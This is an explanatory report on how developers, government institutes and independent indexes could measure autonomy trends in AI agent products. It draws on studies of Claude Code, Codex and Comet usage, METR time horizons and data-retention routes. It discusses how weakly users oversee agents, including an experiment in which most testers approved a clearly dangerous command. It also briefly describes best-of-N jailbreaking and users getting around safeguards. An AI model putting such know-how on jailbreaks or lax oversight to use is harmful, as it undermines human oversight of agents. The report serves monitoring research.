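# Who could track autonomy trends in AI products: developers, government institutes and independent indexes

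## What tracking autonomy in AI products requires

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal, whereas a chatbot leaves the person to act on its answers. Coding assistants, web browsers and office software now include agents, many of which work for long stretches without a person approving each step. No single body measures how fast this autonomy is changing across the market. Developers hold records of how people use their own products, government institutes test models, and academics catalogue what companies publish, but each group has only part of the evidence.

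Autonomy is hard to track partly because "agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. A company can apply that definition to its own records almost mechanically, by looking for tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, includes only products that can work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, change something in their environment and cope with loosely specified instructions. Trackers using these two definitions would count different systems as agents.

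### Capability, permission and use

Suppose a company puts one model into two products. The first is a coding assistant that asks the programmer to approve every command before running it. The second is a maintenance service that picks up bug reports overnight, edits the code, runs the tests and deploys the fix, and sends a message only when it gets stuck. The model's capability, meaning what it can do in a test regardless of what users allow, is the same in both products, but their permitted autonomy differs. Permitted autonomy is how far a product's design and settings allow an agent to work without human direction or approval.

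Exercised autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction or approval in actual use, which the product's design does not determine. A cautious manager may read every fix an agent makes overnight before it goes live, and so closely supervise a product that permits much more autonomy. A programmer using a coding assistant may click "yes" two hundred times a day without reading, so the product's log will record two hundred approvals that involved no real review. A tracker therefore cannot measure exercised autonomy by testing the model or reading the product's manual. It needs records of use, and it must interpret them carefully.

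*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the fullest case for separating autonomy from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, which this report calls permitted autonomy, and treats it as a deliberate choice. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent that has a dozen tools but stops to ask before using any of them has a lot of agency and little autonomy. The number of tools in a product is therefore a poor measure of its autonomy, although it does affect how much harm an unsupervised agent could do.

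### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It cites the levels of driving automation for cars as a later example. For agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

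They illustrate the scale with the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and the two divide the tasks, but the user can take over the agent's share at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment or pause the agent but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot get past something alone, such as a login page, a missing password or an action that needs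 signing off. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse, since in both the agent does the work and sometimes asks the user questions. They differ in the kind of question. For example, a level 3 agent asks what the final report should contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

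These are sketches of possible designs, and a real product's level can change. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default requires the user to approve each action, but the user can switch on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. That moves the product from near the bottom of the scale towards the top, with no new release for an outside observer to notice. The level can also vary with the task. Under identical settings, an agent may finish a small edit without stopping but stop four times during a larger job to ask for credentials or a decision. A tracker that wants one level per product must therefore choose between the default, the maximum and the typical level, and use the same choice throughout. Staufer and colleagues, who assign levels to real products, assess platforms for building agents by the most capable version that a customer could readily configure.

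Feng and colleagues propose an experiment to determine an agent's autonomy level. An evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds a user who only approves or rejects, then one who also gives advice, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. The level reflects the least user involvement the agent needed to pass. The procedure is sensible, but it makes the level depend partly on capability. A weak agent that its developer built to run unattended would fail the first round and get a low level, even though it would still run unattended when customers used it. The result also depends on the pass mark and the difficulty of the tasks. The test is therefore much more useful for measuring how much help an agent needs than how much supervision it gets.

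### What a time horizon measures

The best-known metric in this area, the "time horizon", measures capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%.

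To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve linking the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The formula is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the 50% horizon, the human time at which p equals one half. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve, so it is not an independent measurement.

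GPT-5, which METR added to its page in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Progress is less even on work that requires judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none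 of them useful.

METR explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic compares METR's estimate for one of Anthropic's models, nearly five hours, with turn duration, the time its coding agent runs before it stops, but warns that the two are not directly comparable.

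A more basic reason the horizon cannot stand in for autonomy is that METR's suite has no tasks with repeated exchanges between the agent and a human, as METR (2026) states in a January note on the measure's limits. The test therefore cannot detect changes in how much people approve, correct or interrupt the agent's work. A horizon of some hours also does not mean that people can hand over all shorter work, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The note also reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Using a horizon to estimate how much faster people work would, according to the note, require data on how long they spend prompting, waiting and checking, which would have to come from records of use such as a coding product's logs or screen recordings.

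Some companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons at 80% success with those that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies, and finds the benchmark figures 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark side from a composite index of model scores rather than from METR's own runs, but a gap of that size would still matter to anyone inferring use from tests. The companies' figures measure success on real work but not how closely anyone was monitoring it.

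What a rising horizon does establish is that users could delegate longer tasks than before. Whether they do so is a separate question.

### From single observations to a trend

A single survey of agents measures the level of autonomy at one time. A trend requires at least two measurements of the same thing in the same population, and METR's series shows how easily what is measured can change. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The November update changed the mix of tasks again, so any comparison with earlier results has to allow for that. These are series breaks, changes of definition, sample or method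 that make the figures before and after them not directly comparable. The AI Agent Index has one too, because Staufer and colleagues substantially revised the criteria of the 2024 edition.

Knowing which users are being measured matters just as much, and is harder for products. Suppose experienced users let an agent run without approval in half of their sessions, and newcomers do so in a tenth. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall share is 30%. If the product becomes popular and newcomers come to account for four in five sessions, the share drops to 18%, even though no one has become more careful. Anthropic saw something like this in early 2026. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February, and the company lists that growth among the likely reasons why the product's longest turns became shorter.

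Repeated measurements can show the right trend even when each one is too high or too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If every reading is twice the true value, the growth rate is still correct. But the error has to stay constant, and it might not if, as ErnestScribbler suggests is possible, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. A tracker of agent use that consistently misses a third of the market can still report a sound trend if that third changes in step with the rest. If the tracker increasingly misses the most autonomous customers, its trend will be wrong, and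 its own data may not reveal the error.

### The candidates and four questions for them

Calls for this kind of monitoring predate most of the products. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments lacked sufficiently detailed and timely information about AI. It proposed public investment in measuring AI research, deployment and impacts, with governments playing a central role and contracting out some of the work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assessed three measures for agents: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It also discussed their implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

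Several kinds of body could take on the work, or part of it:

- Developers have telemetry, the records of use that their products and services send back to them.
- Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models, and some governments have legal powers to demand information.
- Independent indexes record or score many products by published rules, mostly from public documents.
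- Outside evaluators such as METR sometimes get a developer's internal data for a particular assessment.
- Intergovernmental bodies gather evidence from many countries into common assessments.

Medicine and aviation also offer precedents. Drug regulators collect reports of harm after a medicine goes on sale. In aviation, crews file confidential reports and airlines pool their flight data.

Bodies this different can be compared on four criteria. One is access, meaning which of three quantities a tracker can observe (capability, permitted autonomy or exercised autonomy) and for what share of all agent use, called its coverage. A body with excellent data on one coding product has deep access but narrow coverage, while an index of public documents has shallow access but broad coverage.

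Independence depends on who can alter, delay or withhold a finding, and on who pays for it. Being outside the company is not enough. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Assessing privacy means asking what the tracker would learn about the people and firms that use agents, and who else could learn it from the tracker. The records that show most clearly whether a person was supervising an agent may also contain that person's code, correspondence or medical details. Chan and colleagues therefore compare versions of their instruments by how intrusive the data collection is as well as how informative the data are.

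Finally, a tracker needs continuity, which means being able to repeat the same measurement for years despite changes in staff, funding, government and product. Even a committed tracker can leave gaps. METR says its capacity is limited and it cannot promise comprehensive coverage. During 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon.

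## Anthropic's measurement of its own agents

A company that sells an agent can record how long the agent ran, whether the user approved its actions, and who stopped it, while outsiders have to guess. Anthropic used such records to study exercised autonomy in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. Most of the study's weaknesses would also affect any other developer studying its own product.

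### Whole sessions and isolated tool calls

Anthropic drew on two sources, one of which was Claude Code, its coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can link the requests within a session and follow the work from the first instruction to the last, including every pause and interruption. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

The other was the public API, the interface through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. Thousands of customers use it to build agents for tasks ranging from customer service to cryptocurrency trading. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. It has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed each call separately, together with the conversation that led up to it. This allowed it to classify individual actions, such as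 sending an email, but not to follow or time an agent's whole job.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to jobs that involve many calls. A job with 200 file edits is 200 times as likely to turn up in the sample as a job with a single call. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls, but its share of customers or jobs could be quite different.

### How a model classifies the records

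Anthropic's researchers study transcripts through a tool, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, rather than reading them. Anthropic has compared it to Google Trends because it shows broad patterns without showing what any one person wrote. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works. Claude goes through a sample of conversations and answers the same written questions about each one. The tool counts the multiple-choice and numerical answers. For open-ended questions, such as what task the user is working on, it converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups similar answers with a standard clustering method, and has Claude write a short description of each group. The tool drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the remaining descriptions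 and the counts.

For the API sample, Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score means that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means that it appeared to be operating independently. Routine checks on the health of a computer system averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each score and treats the scores as a way to compare actions. That works for a single survey but less well for a trend, because a rise from 6 to 7 over a year might only mean that a newer version of Claude gives higher scores for the same behavior.

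The minimum cluster size protects customers, since a cluster containing a single hospital's agent could reveal what that hospital was doing. Anthropic acknowledges that the minimum also hides tasks that only a few customers perform. If only one bank let agents move money between accounts overnight, the rule would remove that cluster from Anthropic's chart of risk and autonomy, however many calls the bank's agents made. New kinds of autonomous work usually begin with a few customers, so this method will tend to detect them late.

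Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the clusters from three later studies. In two weeks they could not identify any user, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This is sensible for privacy, but it will remove more of the rare uses and make new charts harder to compare with old ones.

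Even without such changes, cluster sizes are a poor way to track trends, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is with fixed categories instead. It has published accuracy figures for clusters that describe a conversation's topic, where about 3% of conversations fitted their cluster's description poorly, but not for clusters that describe how the model behaved.

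### The longest turns

A turn in Claude Code ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same.

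The rise therefore occurred in a very small part of the product's use. That part matters to anyone worried about long unsupervised runs, in which an agent can do a lot before anybody checks. The rise is weak evidence about the typical user, whose agent still stopped after less than a minute.

Turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each model release, so Anthropic infers that better models alone don't explain the increase. It concludes that users were gradually letting the agent do more, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is plausible, but the same chart can also support a somewhat larger role for model capability. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter commentary, says that turn length rebounded from its January dip when a new model, Opus 4.6, was released.

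Turn length can also change for reasons unrelated to supervision. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and Anthropic sells a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. Subagents also shorten turns by working on parts of a job at the same time, while more ambitious requests lengthen them. A model that Anthropic trained to ask fewer questions would run longer between stops even if its users behaved as before.

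The January dip coincided with rapid growth in the number of users, and growth alone could produce such a dip. If new users supplied half of all turns and none of their turns ran long, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of established users' turns. The published 99.9th percentile would then fall to what used to be the 99.8th, even if established users had changed nothing.

Anthropic's own staff are a more stable group of users. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures come closer to showing a trend in supervision than turn length does, but they cover only employees of the company that makes the agent.

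### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic also compared new and experienced users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners review each action before it runs, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a higher auto-approve rate means that users check fewer individual steps, but not necessarily that they oversee the agent less.

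Anthropic arranged these percentages by users' experience, not by date, so they do not show that auto-approve became more common over time. They also do not prove that individual users grew more trusting. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start. Following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th would distinguish between the two explanations.

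The interruption rate is also a loose measure of oversight. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The records also cannot show whether anyone was watching during the roughly nine in ten turns that experienced users did not interrupt.

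Anthropic has since published evidence on how carefully people read the requests they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command appeared among the requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful than usual, but the result still suggests that manual approval often involves little checking.

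### When the mix of users changes

New and experienced users behave so differently that the overall average can move in the opposite direction from both groups' averages. The following figures are invented and assume that every user runs the same number of sessions.

| | First period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 1,000, auto-approving 40% of sessions | 1,000, auto-approving 45% of sessions |
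| New users | 1,000, auto-approving 20% of sessions | 4,000, auto-approving 22% of sessions |
| Share of all sessions | 30% | 26.6% |

Both groups grant more autonomy in the later period, yet the overall share falls by 3.4 percentage points because new users now account for four in five sessions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Applying the later mix of users to the first period's rates separates the two effects. It gives an average of 24% (a fifth of 40% plus four fifths of 20%). The change in mix therefore lowers the average by 6 points, from 30% to 24%, and the change in behaviour raises it by 2.6 points, to 26.6%. Anyone tracking behaviour should hold the mix fixed in this way, which requires the developer to publish each group's rate and share of sessions.

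The assumption about sessions also matters. If each experienced user ran ten times as many sessions as each new user, the same behaviour would make the overall share rise slightly, from 38.2% in the first period to 38.4% in the later one. Two analysts with the same logs could thus report opposite trends if one averaged over users and the other over sessions.

The AI search company Perplexity has published an example of users who differ by when they joined. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied the agent built into Perplexity's web browser, Comet, between July and October 2025. The average user from the first group to get access, in July, made nine times as many requests to the agent as the average user who joined when Comet opened to everyone in October. Part of that gap may exist because the July group had about 15 weeks to make requests and the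 October group had about three. But the July users were also twice as likely to have tried the agent at all. An average over all of Comet's users would have changed sharply in October even if no individual user had changed their behavior.

### Human involvement in customers' agents

Anthropic cannot see approvals or interruptions in agents that customers build on the API, so it has to rely on Claude to classify each tool call. Claude classified 73% of the sampled calls as having some human involvement and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

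Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Its researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but that it sometimes detected a human where there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as when an agent moderates messages that people have posted.

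This error could also distort a trend if its size changes. Suppose that humans are really involved in 65% of calls, and that the classifier wrongly detects human involvement in a fifth of the rest. The measured share is 72%. If a better model later makes that mistake in only a tenth of the rest, the measured share drops to 68.5%, and human involvement appears to decline although the true share is still 65%. To avoid this, a developer could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample whenever it switches, and publish both results.

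About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure counts individual calls, and one job can contain hundreds. If irreversible calls were distributed randomly, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The actual distribution is surely uneven, since some agents send emails all day and others only read files. The share of jobs that include an irreversible call would be more useful, but Anthropic cannot calculate it without linking calls into sessions.

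The API data may also make agents look riskier or less supervised than they are. Some of the riskiest clusters, including attempts to steal credentials, looked to Anthropic like security tests. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place. A customer's staff may review an agent's work later, which the API would not record.

### Whether the series continues

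Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend the analysis over time. Its next large study of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), came out in June and covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers could have used data from that period to update the findings on turn length and auto-approve. They instead introduced different measures, which they describe as complementing the earlier ones.

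One of the new measures is who makes the decisions in a session. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions, separates planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The other measure is the number of actions the agent takes per instruction, which averaged around ten and sometimes exceeded 100. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

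The decision shares and action counts are arguably better measures of autonomy than turn length, because a faster model does not change them. They still depend on the mix of users. An instruction from a novice typically set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12, so an influx of novices would lower the average. The report gives both measures for the seven months as a whole, so they could be a starting point for a trend. It leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity and which probably includes much of the least supervised work.

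Anthropic's Economic Index, a separate series of regular reports on how people use its models, has similar breaks. In January, Anthropic (2026) included the degree of autonomy that users gave Claude among the index's five basic measures. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled data at a higher rate, added a new classifier and divided the results by product in more detail. Each change may have improved the index, but to tell whether autonomy rose between the two editions, a reader must first establish how much of any difference comes from the method.

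The largest break in the data came on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user no longer approves actions one by one. In February, users had to choose auto-approve, so how often they used it was some evidence of trust. After the August change, its frequency mainly reflects how many users kept the default. The change also reached customers at different times, because auto mode was at first still optional for large organisations and for people using Claude Code through the API or other companies' cloud services.

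When Anthropic announced the change, it published new figures, including that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. That figure is a share of all interactive sessions, while February's 20% and 40% were rates of full auto-approve among users with different amounts of experience, so the three can't be read as a trend.

### Who can check the figures

Anthropic chose what to measure, which months to cover and which results to publish. Such choices can change what readers conclude even when every figure is correct. A headline about the median turn would have reported little change, while the one about the 99.9th percentile reported that autonomy had nearly doubled. Anthropic also published the median, the later decline and the errors in its classifier, which a company interested only in promotion would have left out. But readers depend on Anthropic to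 be as open when the results are less welcome.

The company also has a stake in how people interpret the findings. In February it advised policymakers against requiring a human to approve every action, arguing that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Six months later it stopped asking for such approval by default. Its experiment with paid testers supports that decision, and the advice may well be right. But a regulator considering an approval rule would be relying on evidence from a company the rule would constrain.

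Outsiders cannot rerun the February analysis because Anthropic keeps the underlying records private. It did publish its classification prompts, so other researchers can apply the method to their own transcripts. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave limited access to its records by letting METR and groups at Stanford University and the University of Oxford design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review the studies only for user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its usage rules, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were free to publish unflattering results.

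This made the research more independent, although Anthropic still controlled the data. It ran the queries, gave the researchers only aggregated results and made the final decision on what to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly where they described how users got around its safeguards. The pilot left out API traffic and business plans, so nobody could use it to check February's findings on customers' agents. Each study drew a separate sample from April and May 2026. Tracking a trend would require studies that follow use over time, and Anthropic notes that it would have to revisit its privacy protections if it supported them.

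Customers can provide another check, because Claude Code can export telemetry to them. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish, a company that analyses software teams' data for them, found a median turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, the latter about twice Anthropic's figure. The figures are hard to compare because Jellyfish's data come from spring 2026 and from its own customers, and include time when the agent is idle. One agent appeared to work for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Jellyfish also counts in whole minutes starting from one, so one minute is the lowest possible median. Its results support the finding that typical turns are very short and a few are much longer, but they cannot confirm that the tail doubled.

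Despite these problems, there is a good case for developers doing this work. An outside body would need access to private transcripts to learn what Anthropic can learn from records it already holds, and transferring those transcripts would create new privacy risks. Anthropic found even its small pilot slow and costly. A developer can repeat a measurement on its own product every week at little extra cost. Anthropic has not committed to publishing a fixed set of measures on fixed dates, with old and new methods run side by side whenever something changes.

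### What OpenAI and Perplexity measure

Other developers' studies do not fill this gap, because they measure other things. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. It compared individual subscribers, organisations and OpenAI's own workers on five measures: amount of output, estimated task length, use of reusable instructions called skills, running time, and number of agents working at once. None of these measures shows how often users approve or interrupt an agent.

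They used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request estimated to take that person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. Unlike METR's time horizon, this measure covers jobs that people actually give to Codex. The estimates come from a sample of 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had let OpenAI train on their data, and do not show whether Codex finished the jobs.

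The "at least one" measure also rises when people use the product more. If 1% of requests exceed eight hours, someone who makes 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making one that large, and someone who makes 50 has about a 39% chance. Heavier use could explain part of the increase even if the typical request stayed the same size. The share of all requests that exceed eight hours would be a cleaner measure of change.

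OpenAI's running times differ from Anthropic's in a similar way. Johnston and colleagues add up the time that each of a user's agents spends working in a day, even when the agents run simultaneously. By this measure, the median OpenAI worker had 2.5 hours of agent work on 11 June 2026, and workers at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours in an average day. Ten agents working for 15 minutes each would also total 2.5 hours, but Anthropic's method would count them as ten 15-minute turns. Running many agents at once is still relevant to autonomy, because one person can watch only so many. Almost 29% of OpenAI's workers ran five or more at once during one week in June, while about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time.

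Changes in who uses the product affect Codex as much as Claude Code. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and June 2026 the number of non-developer users grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations. A total for all Codex users therefore covers a very different group of people at the end of the period than at the start. The study's separate figures for its three groups help, but they do not separate old users from new ones within each group.

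As The Next Web points out, every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product. Its university authors worked on it as paid contractors. The study discloses this and states that OpenAI's own workers are not representative of other organisations.

Perplexity's study of Comet examines who uses the agent and for what. Yang and colleagues classified 55% of requests as personal, 30% as professional and 16% as educational, a much broader range of uses than in either coding product. Their adoption and usage figures do not measure how closely people supervised the agent. They ended their sample on 22 October 2025, the day before Perplexity began releasing a major update to the agent, to avoid mixing the two versions. This limited the study to 15 weeks.

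The three companies report no common measure of supervision, and none of their studies covers certain large parts of the market, so the results are hard to combine into one picture. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reviews the published usage studies before presenting its own data on agents' tools. It finds that the studies concentrate on American platforms and that there is little evidence about Chinese ones.

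## What one developer's logs leave out

The studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity each use records the company already held. How much data a developer holds depends on how a request reaches its model, and a user can switch routes without changing the task.

### One task, four routes

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads six files, edits two, runs the tests three times and, after asking permission, installs a missing package. The agent is a program on the programmer's computer, but the model it uses usually runs on someone else's. Each time the model calls a tool, the program carries out the action and sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far and the result. These 12 tool calls take about 13 requests. An observer has to join the requests into one session to find out how long the agent worked, and needs a record from the program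 to find out who approved the installation, because the approval happened there and not in the model.

If the programmer uses Claude Code on a personal subscription, Anthropic has nearly the whole record. It supplies both the program and the model, and it keeps prompts and outputs from its consumer plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

The programmer's employer may instead have built its own agent on the API under zero data retention, which means the developer does not store prompts or outputs after serving a request. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It also knows how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) each account has used, because it has to bill the customer. Zero data retention can cover Claude Code when a company runs it with its own API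 key, so Anthropic lacks the content of some work done in its own product.

Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, and once the content is gone, Anthropic cannot apply a better method to it. OpenAI offers interfaces that store a conversation or an agent's state on its servers, which would make sessions much easier to reconstruct, but these interfaces are not eligible for zero data retention.

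A company can also buy access to Claude from a cloud reseller such as AWS, Amazon's cloud division, whose Bedrock service runs models from many developers. Under Bedrock's strictest setting, AWS does not store the content or share it with the model's developer, though it still counts tokens for billing. Anthropic presumably learns the total sales, but it cannot see what any agent did.

Finally, the programmer can download an open-weight model and run it on the same computer as the agent. No outside company handles the requests, so none stores their content or bills for them. The model's developer may know how many people downloaded it, but each downloaded copy can handle a single request or millions.

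| Route | Who holds the content | Who holds only counts or billing data | Who can join requests into a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app, consumer plan | User and developer | Nobody else | User and developer |
| API, zero data retention | Customer | Developer, which also keeps safety classifier results | Customer |
| Bedrock, no retention | Customer | AWS; the developer at most has totals | Customer |
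| Open-weight model on the user's machine | User | Nobody | User |

The customer or user appears in every row only because the agent runs on their side. Many will not have kept the logs.

One product can use several of these routes. Zed's *AI Privacy*, a guide for users of a code editor with built-in AI, lists several ways to access models, including hosting through Zed, the user's own API key, existing subscriptions, gateways that pass requests to many developers, and local models. Zed keeps no prompts by default. So a tracker that knows someone uses Zed does not know which company, if any, has a record of what the agent did.

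The missing records are a biased sample. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to insist on zero data retention, and their agents may handle payments, patient files or privileged documents. A developer could therefore have excellent data on hobbyists' coding projects and almost none on the work where unsupervised mistakes do the most harm.

### The June 2026 retention rule

Anthropic narrowed this gap in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to measuring autonomy. On 9 June it released two versions of one model, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs from both, wherever customers used them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data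 Retention* points out that this rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic was already keeping that data.

The stated purpose was to detect misuse that no single request reveals. In what Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each may look like an ordinary failed attempt on its own. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic said its staff could not read the conversations by default, and a small set of approved reviewers could see them only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag. It said a tamper-proof log would record every access, and that it would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged the data or the law required keeping it.

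The change was greater on Bedrock, because AWS had always kept customers' content from the models' developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, customers could use the new models only under the `provider_data_share` setting, and AWS warned that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. Three days later, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models to comply with a US export control directive, but they have since returned.

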